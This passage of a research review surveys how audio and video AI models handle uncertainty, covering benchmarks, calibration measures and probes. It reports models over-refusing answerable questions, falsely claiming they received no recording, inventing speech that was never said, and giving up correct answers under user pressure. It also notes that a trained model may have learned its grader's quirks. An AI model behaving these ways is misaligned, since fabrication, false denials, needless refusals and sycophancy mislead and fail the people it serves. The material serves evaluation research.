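Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, recognised nearly every animal. But when the right animal was missing from the list, it chose a wrong one about four times in five. *AQUA-Bench* describes this as a forced-choice bias, a tendency to pick a listed answer even when none is right. Results also varied with the type of sound. GPT-4o Audio rejected 51 percent of the lists without the right animal, but only 8 percent of those without the right musical instrument.

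The near-zero results for Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from Nvidia, may be partly because the test always lists the abstention option last. In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, Grace and Wang (2026) moved the right answer through all the positions. Audio Flamingo 3 got 19.7 percent right when the answer was E, the last option, and 54.5 percent when it was A to D. Option order can't explain Qwen2.5-Omni's result, though, because that model readily chose the last option in the other two kinds of question.

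All the models did better when the prompt told them to choose "none of the above" if no listed answer seemed right. Telling them to reason first about whether the question was answerable nearly tripled Qwen2.5-Omni's score on lists without the right animal. Both prompts suggest that there may be no answer, so the gains can't be credited to reasoning alone. *AQUA-Bench* lists the same accuracy on ordinary questions with and without the reasoning prompt, so its results don't show whether that prompt made models reject answerable questions too often.

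### Denying a recording or inventing its content

*HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) covers unnecessary refusals as well as false answers, using 5,720 questions about speech, everyday sounds and music. When asked whether two speakers' voices overlap, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that, as an AI, it didn't have access to external audio files. When asked what the woman says in a recording where no woman speaks, Gemini asked for the recording, and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal replied that there was no audio clip.

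Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2-Audio refused most often. Qwen2-Audio refused mainly on certain tasks, such as counting words or comparing how fast two words were spoken, while Gemini refused across most of the test. Gemini answered 10 percent of the yes-or-no questions about overlapping voices correctly, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. But it correctly named 84 percent of the animals in *AQUA-Bench*, so it can evidently process sound. Its replies alone can't show whether it wrongly denied having a recording or whether a technical fault kept some recordings from reaching it. A developer who sees such replies should check what the model received before trying to change its behaviour.

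Zhao and colleagues count "I cannot determine" and "I don't have access to the recording" as the same kind of refusal, but they differ for the user. The first may be too cautious. The second is false if the model received the recording, and it leads the user to upload the file again.

Some models in the same test also invented speech. Asked what the speaker says in a recording with no intelligible speech, Phi-4-Multimodal reported an appeal to subscribe for more videos, Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!", and GPT-4o Audio produced a passage about rising tuition costs. Only one of the eleven models, Step-Audio 2, correctly replied that there was white noise. Models can still answer when the recording is completely silent. *AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) found that Audio Flamingo 3 chose an answer for every silent recording and Qwen3-Omni for 17 to 39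 percent of them, depending on the test.

Short gaps may be harder for models to detect than total silence. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced only the words containing the answer with noise. In one dialogue, a speaker asked about food says "I like [noise] the most", and all four models shown detected that the food was missing. In another, the first speaker likes Miami and the second replies "[noise] is my favorite city", and the models named a city anyway.

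Huang and colleagues gave a full point for a reply that pointed out the gap and asked about it, and half a point for a plain refusal. On short dialogues, Gemini 2.5 scored 63 out of 100 and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 1. On longer passages, Gemini scored only 11, so it can't have declined to answer more than about 22 percent of the time. Most models did better when the gap around the missing word was wider. With documents and diagrams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly noticed a hidden page more often than a cropped drawing.

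### How synthetic speech reversed a conclusion

A voice assistant usually has no list of options to choose from, so it can invent any answer. Nesterenko and colleagues studied invented answers in November 2026 by asking two systems for open-ended replies. One was Qwen2-Audio, which takes in sound directly, and the other was a speech-recognition cascade, in which Whisper transcribed the recording and the text model Qwen2.5-7B answered from the transcript.

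The cascade was included to help locate the source of errors. If it declines a question for which Qwen2-Audio invents an answer, the recording must have contained enough information to show that the answer was missing, because the cascade's transcript comes from the same recording. Qwen2-Audio's mistake would then seem to be in reasoning rather than hearing.

Nesterenko and colleagues began with synthetic readings of 40 passages and 100 questions. The recordings did not contain answers to 40 of the questions. These 40 asked about a person or thing the passage never mentions, asked for a missing detail about something it does mention, or assumed something it never establishes. For example, when asked who printed Luther's writings of 1521, Qwen2-Audio named Johann Gutenberg, who had died in 1468.

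The second test uses human recordings and has 376 questions about passages read aloud by 40 people. Crowdworkers wrote 235 of the questions to look answerable even though they aren't. Both systems took each test with a plain prompt and with an abstention prompt, which gave them a fixed sentence to use if the audio didn't contain the information. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that got an invented answer, and the over-refusal rate with the abstention prompt.

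| Test | System | Invented, plain prompt | Invented, abstention prompt | Over-refusal, abstention prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech | Qwen2-Audio | 92.5 | 17.5 | 61.7 |
| Synthetic speech | Cascade | 62.5 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Human speech | Qwen2-Audio | 94.0 | 69.8 | 0.7 |
| Human speech | Cascade | 87.2 | 67.7 | 11.3 |

The cascade looked far better on synthetic speech. With the abstention prompt, it invented an answer to one of the 40 unanswerable questions, while Qwen2-Audio did so for seven. Qwen2-Audio reached seven only by declining most questions of every kind, including 62 percent of those it should have answered. This would have supported the idea that Qwen2-Audio's audio perception is adequate but its reasoning is poor.

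The cascade's advantage disappeared on human speech. Both systems invented answers to more than two-thirds of the unanswerable questions even with the abstention prompt, and the cascade refused more of the answerable ones.

The two tests differed in both the voices and the questions. To separate these effects, Nesterenko and colleagues compared synthetic and human readings of the same passages on 214 questions, 126 of them unanswerable. With the abstention prompt, the cascade invented answers to 11.1 percent of the unanswerable questions when the voice was synthetic and 65.9 percent when it was human. Switching to the human voice made it worse on 72 questions and better on 3. Qwen2-Audio's rate went from 78.6 to 72.2 percent, a difference that could be chance. Its high rate in the second test came mainly from the crowdworkers' questions, which drew invented answers with either kind of voice.

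In the cascade, the passage, question and text model stayed the same and only the transcript changed, so the extra inventions must have come from differences in the transcript. Whisper made more mistakes with human readers, writing "Ontario" for "Monterey" and "Can Balik" for "Khanbaliq". A garbled name may make it harder for the text model to tell that the passage isn't about what the question asks, but the study doesn't isolate which errors caused the extra inventions.

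Paired results from Nesterenko and colleagues suggest that a better speech recogniser in front of a text model could help a lot, although they conclude that it wouldn't solve the problem. The same text model invented far fewer answers to the same questions when it was given the cleaner transcripts of synthetic speech. The researchers used a mid-sized version of Whisper, and the test is worth repeating with a stronger recogniser or hand-corrected transcripts.

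Developers should test voice products on human recordings, because synthetic speech can make a cascade look much more careful than it is. Even these human recordings were fairly easy to transcribe, since people were reading English text aloud. Conversation, with its hesitations and interruptions, may be harder.

### Predicting an invented answer

Nesterenko and colleagues also tried to predict which unanswerable questions Qwen2-Audio would answer anyway. They first used semantic entropy over ten sampled replies, which did no better than chance (AUROC 0.506).

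They attribute this to the model's consistency. On 92 percent of the unanswerable questions, all ten replies received the same verdict, usually that the model had invented an answer. Semantic entropy is 0 whether the model invents the same answer ten times or gives the same refusal ten times, so it can't distinguish consistent invention from consistent refusal.

The second method was a probe, a small statistical model that predicts behaviour from another model's internal state. The researchers gave Qwen2-Audio the recording and the question, and saved the vectors it computed at several layers before it wrote anything. They used these vectors to fit a linear regression that predicts what share of the ten sampled replies would be inventions. The probe needs only one pass through the model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.773 with the vector from the last position of the prompt, halfway through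 the model's 32 layers.

Vectors taken from the audio part of the prompt were little or no use. Nesterenko and colleagues infer that the warning sign lies in how the model combined the question with the recording rather than in how it encoded the sound.

The figure of 0.773 is uncertain. It is the best of 16 combinations of layer and position, although several others reached at least 0.73. The model tended to decline on only 25 of the 235 questions, so the 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.67 to 0.86. The researchers kept all questions about the same passage together when they split the data for training and testing. When they didn't, AUROC was close to 1 because the probe could recognise the recording.

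The probe is also further from practical use than its high score might lead readers to expect. Nesterenko and colleagues propose that a chatbot could run it before replying and abstain if the risk of invention is high. But they trained and tested it only on unanswerable questions, so it learned to distinguish inventions from refusals rather than from correct answers, as it would need to in use. A probe that only detected whether the model was about to answer would score well on this test, but it would block correct answers along with invented ones. The next step is to measure over-refusal on a test that includes answerable questions.

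### Which uncertainty measures work on audio

Two other studies found semantic entropy much more useful. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, April 2026) compared five uncertainty measures on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni and on Audio Flamingo 3. On four general audio tests, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84. A simpler version, which counts how often the model chooses each option, did about as well, and P(True) was usually slightly lower, at 0.61 to 0.82.

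The two weakest measures used the probability of the whole reply. One, predictive entropy, averages −log(probability) over ten sampled replies, and the other divides this by the number of tokens. They scored between 0.54 and 0.73. Both count uncertainty about wording as uncertainty about the answer, which probably explains much of their weakness.

In September, Grace and Wang found that token probabilities could work best. They tested four open models on five audio tests and told each model to begin its reply with the letter of its chosen option. The probability of the first token had an average AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.708 for the version of semantic entropy that counts options over ten samples. The conflict with Kuan and colleagues' result is less direct than it seems, because the first token contained the whole decision, while Kuan and colleagues' token measures covered every word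 of the reply.

When Grace and Wang removed the answer options from four of the tests, the first token became less informative. Semantic entropy (0.697) and the entropy of the reply's least certain token (0.694) then worked best. The second measure suits a chatbot that answers in free text because it doesn't require extra replies.

The ranking changed much more on *AQUA-Bench*, which has unanswerable questions. The table compares three of Grace and Wang's measures on that test and on the general test MMAU. In the self-check, the model judged whether the audio supported its answer.

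| Model | MMAU, first token | MMAU, ten samples | MMAU, self-check | AQUA-Bench, first token | AQUA-Bench, ten samples | AQUA-Bench, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

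On MMAU, the self-check was the weakest of the three for every model. On *AQUA-Bench*, it was easily the best for two models but worse than chance for Phi-4-Multimodal, whose self-check favored wrong answers over right ones. Kuan and colleagues saw a similar split with P(True). Its AUROC on *AQUA-Bench* was 0.79 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni but 0.52 for the 3-billion-parameter version. A token measure did best for the smaller model.

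Self-check scores also depend on how the tester runs the check. On MMAU, Kuan and colleagues measured 0.82 for P(True) with the larger Qwen2.5-Omni, but the two self-checks that Grace and Wang report for the same model both scored below 0.60. A published score, even one for the same model, is therefore not enough reason for a developer to choose a self-check.

A model with a high AUROC may still be unusable. In Kuan and colleagues' results for *AQUA-Bench*, Audio Flamingo 3 had the best AUROC for P(True), at 0.89. But it answered only 18 percent of the questions correctly, perhaps partly because the abstention option came last. When they removed its least certain answers step by step, its accuracy averaged across all the steps was still only 40 percent.

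### What happens without the audio

Grace and Wang also tested whether these measures depend on the recording. They removed either the audio or the question but kept the answer options. Without the question, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points and AUROC by 0.010 on average. Without the audio, accuracy fell by 17.8 points and AUROC by 0.101.

They conclude that uncertainty in these models depends much more on the audio than on the text of the question. The comparison somewhat understates the role of the question, because the answer options often make the question obvious. If the options are "a dog barking" and "a car horn", a model can pick the one that matches the audio without being given the question.

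The models' uncertainty rose when the audio was missing, with the ten-sample measure going up by about a quarter. The AUROC loss of 0.101 therefore doesn't mean that they didn't respond to the missing audio. More of their correct answers were lucky guesses, as with the darkest food photos, and this lowers the AUROC of any measure. AUROC also can't show whether uncertainty rises enough for the model to stop answering, which matters more to a user.

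### Why the results for semantic entropy differ

Semantic entropy scored 0.65 to 0.85 in most of Kuan and colleagues' tests but 0.506 in Nesterenko and colleagues' test, mainly because they used it for different purposes. Kuan and colleagues, like Grace and Wang, used it to separate right answers from wrong ones, which works when a model's answers vary because the sound is unclear. Nesterenko and colleagues used it to separate invented answers from refusals on questions that all lacked an answer, and a model can invent answers as consistently as it refuses.

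The answer format probably matters too. A model given a list of options can switch between several plausible wrong answers, while one replying freely may invent the same answer each time. *AQUA-Bench* also mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, so a measure can score well partly because it varies with the type of question.

Semantic entropy is therefore a reasonable check on whether a model heard something correctly, but a low value is poor evidence that the recording contains the answer at all.

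Grace and Wang gave models their earlier answers along with their own uncertainty scores and asked them to revise the answers. Accuracy fell by 10 to 12 percentage points, and by as much as 24 when the models reasoned first. Developers may do better to let separate software act on the score.

### Noise and crowded recordings

A cascade could in principle flag unclear words by passing the recogniser's confidence to its text model. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested how reliable that confidence is. They played 400 sentences to an English version of Whisper at 29 levels of noise, using noise that resembled speech but contained no words.

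Whisper's accuracy began to fall quickly below 0 decibels, where noise is louder than speech. Its calibration lasted longer, with confidence still reflecting the added mistakes until somewhere between −5 and −10 decibels, where noise has three to ten times the power of speech. Beyond that, confidence became much less reliable. Tokens that were wrong despite a confidence of at least 70 percent rose from 5 percent of all tokens in the mildest noise to 22 percent in the worst. These figures exclude transcripts that simple checks had already flagged as obvious inventions.

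Huo and colleagues then trained a small add-on to find overconfident tokens and lower their confidence by temperature scaling. In heavy noise, it cut ECE from 0.086 to 0.036. But between −5 and 0 decibels, where Whisper had been well calibrated, it doubled ECE from 0.038 to 0.076. Developers who use such a correction should check it at every noise level users are likely to encounter.

Recordings with many sounds at once can also be hard for models. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Event Audio Grounding in Audio LLMs* (Lee, Jung and Lee, March 2026) tested four models with yes-or-no questions about the sounds in 71,000 clips. As the number of sounds in a clip rose from one to five, the share of present sounds that the models detected fell by about 29 percentage points, and the share of absent sounds that they reported hearing rose by about 8 points. Only 0.5 percent of the clips had five sounds,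 so the results for those clips are the least certain.

The models' internal confidence in correct answers fell as clips became more crowded, but their confidence in wrong answers showed no consistent trend. Some drop is appropriate when the task gets harder, but if confidence drops only for correct answers, they become harder to tell apart from wrong ones by confidence.

The wording of the question also affected how often models reported absent sounds as present. Audio Flamingo 3 did so 3.4 percent of the time when Lee and colleagues asked "Does this audio contain the sound of" and 21 percent of the time when they asked "Is there any occurrence of". Wordings that produced fewer false alarms generally also made models miss more of the sounds that were present.

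## Conflicting picture and sound, and live conversation

When picture, sound and text contradict each other, the omni models tested so far register the conflict, but they abstain on the wrong items and stay too confident. Tests of live conversation have mostly measured whether a model correctly says that something is absent, and hardly at all whether a justified doubt lasts from one turn to the next.

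### When the channels contradict each other

Al Nazi and colleagues built OMD-Bench (March 2026) around 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog, thunder and a ticking clock, that people can recognise from a video, a sound or a short written passage alone. Annotators given only one channel identified the object or event 93 to 95 percent of the time, whichever channel it was. Because people do about equally well with each channel, a model's reliance on one is much harder to justify than in ordinary footage, where one channel often carries more information than the others and favouring it may be a good use of the evidence.

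Each of the 255 questions requires a model to recognise an object and recall a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. The researchers tested all eight combinations of keeping the original video, sound and text or replacing them with material about other objects. They did this once with real recordings and once with AI-generated ones, making 4,080 items. Annotators chose the answer that the most channels supported, or abstained if answers tied for the most support.

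The table shows how often people and six of the ten models abstained on the generated recordings when the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning.

| | None replaced | One replaced | Two replaced | All three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.9 | 14.5 | 31.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 3.9 | 10.5 | 28.5 | 63.9 |
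| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| Phi-4 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 18.4 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

Every model abstained more often as more of the three channels were replaced with wrong ones. When all three were replaced, people abstained on about 98 percent of items, while no model abstained on more than 82 percent. When two were replaced, people almost always answered, but the models abstained on 5 to 44 percent of items.

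Al Nazi and colleagues summarise this as an abstention calibration error, the average gap between a model's abstention rate and people's across the four levels. Gemini 2.5 did best, with a gap of 15.8 points. Gemini 2.0 and VideoLLaMA2 had similar gaps, at 21.1 and 22.4 points, but Gemini 2.0 abstained far too often on items that people could answer and VideoLLaMA2 almost never abstained, so a developer choosing between them needs the abstention rates at each level.

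The finding that models abstain too often when two channels are replaced is less certain than the other findings. The researchers drew each replacement separately, so the three channels usually show three different things, such as a guitar, a train and a cat. That looks like a tie, and the researchers' own rule is to abstain when there is a tie. People could probably still answer because the list of options included the right answer for the guitar but usually no answer for the train or the cat. Without that list, two Qwen3-Omni models got only 3 to 9 percent of these items right. A phone user supplies no such list, so it would be sensible for a chatbot to decline to choose among three unrelated things.

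The models' internal confidence fell much less than their accuracy. With two channels replaced, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5 to 70.5 percent, but the average probability of its chosen option fell only from 99.7 to 98.5 percent. With all three replaced, its accuracy was 60 percent and its confidence was still 96.9 percent. VideoLLaMA2's confidence fell further, from 93 to 73 percent, but its accuracy dropped to 16 percent. The fault is the gap between confidence and accuracy rather than high confidence alone, because a model can be rightly confident that it should abstain. These figures don't show what the models would have said if asked how sure they were.

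### Relying on text and neglecting sound

The next table shows average accuracy for the ten models, which was 90 percent when all the channels agreed.

| Channel | Accuracy when only this channel is replaced | Accuracy when only this channel is intact |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.5 | 79.6 |
| Video | 83.9 | 68.7 |
| Sound | 89.3 | 36.4 |

Replacing the text did by far the most harm, even though the video and sound still agreed. In one item, the video and sound were of a car, but the text was about bells. Gemini 2.5 answered a question about the car's origins by naming the home of medieval bell foundries. In another, GPT-4o mini's answer mentioned a sound like a gunshot but then followed an unrelated passage about Egyptian religion.

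This reliance may come partly from the material, because a written passage can hold more clues than a short clip, as Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge. Someone filming a shelf doesn't usually supply a passage of text, but the chatbot may still receive captions, a transcript or text visible in the picture. A mistake in any of these could override what the camera and microphone recorded.

Replacing the sound made almost no difference, which suggests that the models hardly used it when they had other input. The paper makes the stronger claim that sound was harmful for seven of the ten models, based on Shapley values. These measure how much accuracy changes when a channel is restored, averaged over all combinations of the other two. For Gemini 2.5, the value for sound was −0.07.

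This negative value is largely a product of the scoring. Gemini 2.5 scored 60 percent when all three channels were wrong and the correct reply was to abstain. It scored 37 percent when the sound was restored and the correct reply became the factual answer. A model that abstains in both cases is right only in the first, so restoring the sound appears to hurt it. This comparison accounts for Gemini 2.5's entire negative value. The three models with positive values for sound were also the three least often right when all three channels were wrong. The results support the claim that these models neglect sound, but not that sound misleads them.

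### Why reasoning helps abstention and raises confidence

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the abstention calibration error for eight of the ten on the generated recordings, by less than two points each, and for six on the real recordings, by at most 2.9 points. The error fell mainly because the models answered more often. Gemini 2.0's abstention rate fell from 43.8 to 24.2 percent with two channels replaced, and from 81.4 to 50.8 percent with all three replaced. Its rate moved a total of 37 points closer to people's over the three levels where people answered, and 31 points further away where people abstained. Its average error therefore fell slightly, even though it now answered about half of the questions for which it had no good evidence.

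When every channel was replaced, six of the ten models (seven on the real recordings) abstained less often if they reasoned first. Written reasoning helps a model work out which channel fits the question, but when none fits, the model can use it to justify an answer anyway. Given a passage from *Black Beauty* and a question about cats, the small model MiniCPM-o 2.6 reasoned that being born on a farm fitted the life of a cat, and answered the question.

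Reasoning also pushed internal confidence close to 100 percent at every level of conflict for six of the eight models that exposed token probabilities. This is probably because the reasoning names an answer before the model writes the letter of its choice, so the letter's probability mostly reflects whether the model will copy its own conclusion. Without reasoning, Qwen3-Omni Instruct's confidence fell from 95 to 81 percent as the conflict grew, but with reasoning it stayed at 100 percent. Its average risk over all cut-offs rose from 8.5 to 21 percent with reasoning, because near-identical confidence levels can't rank answers. VITA-1.5's confidence instead fell with reasoning, and its ECE on generated recordings halved, from 0.18 to 0.09.

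A developer using token probabilities with a reasoning model should therefore not rely on the probability of the final letter. Sampling the whole reasoning several times and comparing the answers takes more compute, but it can reveal doubt that this probability does not show.

OMD-Bench tests contradictory evidence, not evidence that gradually weakens. Each replacement is clear and complete, whereas a user's sound is more likely to be muffled than to come from another scene. A model could do well on this test and still miss a half-legible label. The multiple-choice format also makes abstaining easier. When all three channels were replaced, the two Qwen3-Omni models chose the abstention option 57 to 72 percent of the time, but without options they gave a suitable refusal only 8 to 22 percent of the time. GPT-4o mini received a written description of the sound, not the sound itself. All ten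 models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### When the question is part of the recording

In OmniVChat-Bench (He et al., September 2026), the user speaks the question in the clip, as in a real video call. The benchmark has 2,800 AI-generated dialogues in English and Chinese, and people checked every clip. It also has 360 clips in Chinese that people recorded on their phones. The models give open-ended replies, and a language model, Qwen3.7-Max, grades each reply against a list of criteria without seeing the video.

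The criteria are arranged in tiers. Tier 0 checks that the reply is in the user's language, and failing it gives a score of zero. Each later criterion earns one point, but only if the reply has met everything in the earlier tiers. The score is

points earned / all criteria after tier 0.

In one clip, a user asks what pattern is on a white mug. The pattern is a red reindeer silhouette. Tier 1 requires the answer to mention the reindeer, tier 2 requires the colour and the silhouette, and tier 3 requires a relaxed tone. "It's a red reindeer" earns two of the four points, or 0.5. A charming reply about a red snowflake earns nothing because it fails tier 1, so a model can't make up for a wrong answer with style.

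One of the five categories, anti-hallucination, covers questions about absent objects and false claims that the picture contradicts. The 11 released systems scored between 0.103 (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B) and 0.637 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) in this category. The other three Gemini models scored 0.57 to 0.60, while the best system from another company, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, scored 0.361. The systems tested include models from 2026, so newer models have this fault too.

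These scores measure helpfulness as well as honesty. In one item, a man evacuated from a subway asks the chatbot to read the big red sign above him, but there is no such sign. A reply that says only that no red sign is visible is honest, but it earns one point out of four. The other three points are for describing what is visible, suggesting that he ask a worker, and acknowledging the urgency. A system with a low score may therefore be inventing signs, or it may be giving truthful but brief replies.

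He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-Omni-Instruct on 5,600 other generated dialogues using reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several replies and training favours those with higher rewards. Their method, OmniVChat-RL, rewards brevity, style and correctness, which is judged by the same kind of rubric, but its reward has no term for confidence. The anti-hallucination score rose from 0.186 to 0.667, higher than that of every released system. A version trained without the brevity reward reached 0.733, perhaps because longer replies can meet more of the criteria.

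The gain probably reflects more than a habit of denying things. The score for linking speech to the correct objects and speakers also rose, from 0.573 to 0.713, and many of the questions in that category are about things that are present. Scores on the human recordings rose from 0.402 to 0.632 over all the categories they cover. But the same language model supplied the rewards and graded the final test, so the trained model may have learned some of that grader's scoring tendencies. Six graders gave one set of Gemini 3.7 Flash replies similar anti-hallucination scores, from 0.585 to 0.644, but He and colleagues did not use the other graders to measure the effect of training.

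The example replies suggest that this category rewards correcting a user whose description doesn't match the video. When a user calls a bright yellow sweater navy blue, the reference reply corrects the colour and then explains how to wash wool. When a woman says her cup has a green Starbucks logo on the outside, the reference reply describes a pale yellow cup with a bear on it and says there is no such logo. The camera shows only one side of the cup, so "I don't see one on this side" would be more accurate.

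OmniVChat-Bench therefore rewards correct denial rather than graded doubt, because its anti-hallucination items have definite answers that the model must give to pass. In one recorded example that does call for doubt, a user asks whether there is water in the tallest cup, and the reference reply begins, "I cannot see inside the cup, so I am not sure". But this item belongs to the category for understanding references, because it also tests whether the model knows which cup the user means, so it doesn't count towards the anti-hallucination score.

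### Asking for probabilities

*Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, April 2026) presents a test of graded doubt. The model receives a claim with a text, an audio clip, a video or a combination of these, and must give the probability that the claim is true. Four annotators judged 2,526 pairs of videos and claims about ten news events, such as the Notre-Dame fire. They estimated the probability of each claim from 0 to 100 percent and noted whether they had used the picture, the sound or both. Their estimates come close to measuring what Ortiz calls warrant.

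However, the models' instructions call for 0 percent both when a recording contradicts a claim and when it is unrelated to the claim. A video of a cathedral tower with no fire in view may be only weak evidence about whether another part of the building is burning, so 0 percent would be far too low as a probability. The number is better read as a measure of how much the recording supports the claim. The human judgments also cluster near 0 and 100 percent, so the test has relatively few cases in the middle, where hedges matter most.

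Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion parameters, called CLUE. Because they had few human probabilities for training, they had a larger model judge each recording and claim five times and used the average. CLUE has 100 special tokens that each stand for a level of confidence. Instead of choosing one, it spreads its probability over all of them, and the result is the weighted average:

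estimate = sum over tokens of (confidence level × probability of that token).

If CLUE puts 70 percent of its probability on the token for 0.8 and 30 percent on the token for 0.4, its estimate is 0.68. A model that writes its number as ordinary text tends to give round values such as 0.5 and 0.8.

The table shows the mean squared difference from the human judgments, so lower is better.

| Model | Picture only | Sound only | Picture and sound |
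|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 7 billion parameters | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 0.105 | not tested | not tested |
| CLUE, writing a number | 0.101 | 0.034 | 0.098 |
| CLUE, weighted average | 0.078 | 0.084 | 0.079 |

With picture and sound together, training roughly halved the squared error. The typical error, which is its square root, fell from about 39 to 28 percentage points, which is still large. The weighted average did better with pictures, but writing a number did much better with sound alone, and the paper doesn't explain why.

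Qwen3-VL's results also show that accurate verdicts don't guarantee accurate probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues turned the task into yes-or-no judgments of the picture alone, Qwen3-VL was right 81 percent of the time and CLUE 75 percent, even though CLUE's probabilities were closer to people's. The test used only ten events and four annotators, which is too narrow to show how CLUE would perform in a dark kitchen or on a noisy street.

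### Whether doubt survives pressure

If a chatbot says "It looks like cumin, but the label is in shadow" and the user answers "It's definitely turmeric", the chatbot should still admit that it can't read the label. It can accept the user's word, since the user may have opened the jar, but the picture is no clearer. There seems to be no published test with video or sound that checks whether a chatbot keeps its hedge in such an exchange. The closest tests measure whether models give up correct answers.

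Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five recent models on images of clocks, tissue samples, maths figures and people in everyday scenes. They kept only the questions each model first answered correctly, then had the user put forward a wrong answer in a second turn. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, averaged over five kinds of pressure.

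| Model | Adopted the user's wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 54.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23.6 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 10.8 |

Plainly stating the wrong answer got the models to change their answers most often, 52 percent of the time on average, while a user who stressed their own certainty succeeded only 24 percent of the time. The picture had not changed, so the models had no new visual reason to switch.

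Having already answered a question did not make every model less likely to give in to pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in more often when the pressure came in a second turn than when it came with the original question (51 versus 40 percent), while Grok gave in much less often in the second turn (11 versus 37 percent). Developers therefore can't infer how a model behaves in conversation from a single-turn test.

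Islam and colleagues also had language models judge whether the written reasoning shifted toward the user's claim, even when the final answer stayed the same. This detects wavering that doesn't show in the answer, but it doesn't measure how sure the model was or whether its doubt was justified. A reply such as "It still looks like ten past four to me, but the hands are close together" keeps the right answer and may express a reasonable doubt. A useful test would record such doubt separately from shifts toward the user's claim.

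The benchmark SYAUDIO, from *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), tests audio models for the same weakness, including with challenges such as "Are you sure?". It also varies the speed of the speech. Qwen2-Audio yielded slightly more often when speech was faster on one of two scores (correlation 0.25). For GPT-4o mini's audio version, the correlation was 0.21, which could be chance. This is weak evidence that models may be easier to sway when the sound is harder to follow.

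Research on text suggests that a model's internal confidence may not warn of a wrong answer either. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) notes that most calibration work covers single questions, and extends that work to conversations in which users disagree with the model. According to a summary of related work in *Not One Belief* (2026), persuasion makes calibration worse, and the probability a model assigns to its reply can rise as it switches to a wrong answer. A monitor that checked only for falling confidence would miss such a switch.

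### When a better view arrives

A chatbot should also stop hedging once the evidence is clear. If the user turns on the light and films the jar again, the chatbot should read the label and drop the "it looks like".

A chatbot may not look properly at a new picture. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested this by swapping the image after a model had begun to reason about it. The model failed to take in the new image when its own reasoning contained a phrase like "let me check again", but it largely recovered when the user explicitly asked it to check again. The model could therefore see the change, and a developer could add such a request whenever a new picture arrives. The test didn't replace a poor image with a better version, and it didn't score hedges.

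In a live stream, the evidence may arrive after the question, so several tests score when a model answers. *StreamReady* (Azad, Vineet and Rawat, 2026) lowers a model's score for answering before the relevant moment or long after it. *AskStream* (2026) lets a model wait, ask the user for missing information or answer. The prompt tells the model to ask only when further watching can't supply what is missing, which is a sensible rule for a chatbot too. But it also tells the model that every question requires it to ask once, so the results can't show whether a model recognises when it needs to ask.

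A model's internal confidence is a poor guide to whether the evidence has appeared yet. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) played videos up to different points and compared the models' confidence with timestamps of the relevant events. On questions from NExT-GQA, which uses everyday videos, confidence separated clips with the evidence from clips without it with an AUROC of only 0.58. The amount of video played was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.63. A model can be confident about the colour of an object that hasn't appeared yet because objects of that kind are usually the same colour.

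A probe of the model's internal state reached 0.73 on the same clips. Its predictions depended on the question as well as the picture. When Ben-Ami and colleagues kept the same frames but switched to a question whose evidence was elsewhere in the video, the probe's prediction reversed in 66 percent of cases. Using the probe alongside confidence to decide when to answer raised accuracy by up to 9.75 percentage points over using confidence alone. The gain depended heavily on the task, and the tests replayed recorded videos rather than using live video.

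*Not One Belief* describes a proposed version of ECE for text that requires a model's confidence to rise steadily as it receives correct hints. A video version could use increasingly bright clips of the same jar. But in the same paper, new evidence corrected persistent errors only when it contained the answer word for word, so a clearer view of the label might help a model more than a clearer view of the spice.

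OmniVChat-Bench has 250 multi-turn dialogues, but it doesn't test whether a model maintains its own hedge, because it supplies the earlier replies and scores only the last one. A tester could instead start with a dark clip that the model has just hedged about, keep that reply in the conversation, and try four different second turns.

| Second turn | Appropriate reply |
|---|---|
| The user insists that it is turmeric, with no new footage | Accepts that the user may know, but still can't read the label |
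| The user claims to have turned on the light, but the new clip is just as dark | Keeps the hedge and mentions that the picture is still dark |
| A brighter clip confirms the first guess | Gives the same answer without the hedge |
| A brighter clip shows a different label | Corrects the answer without a hedge |

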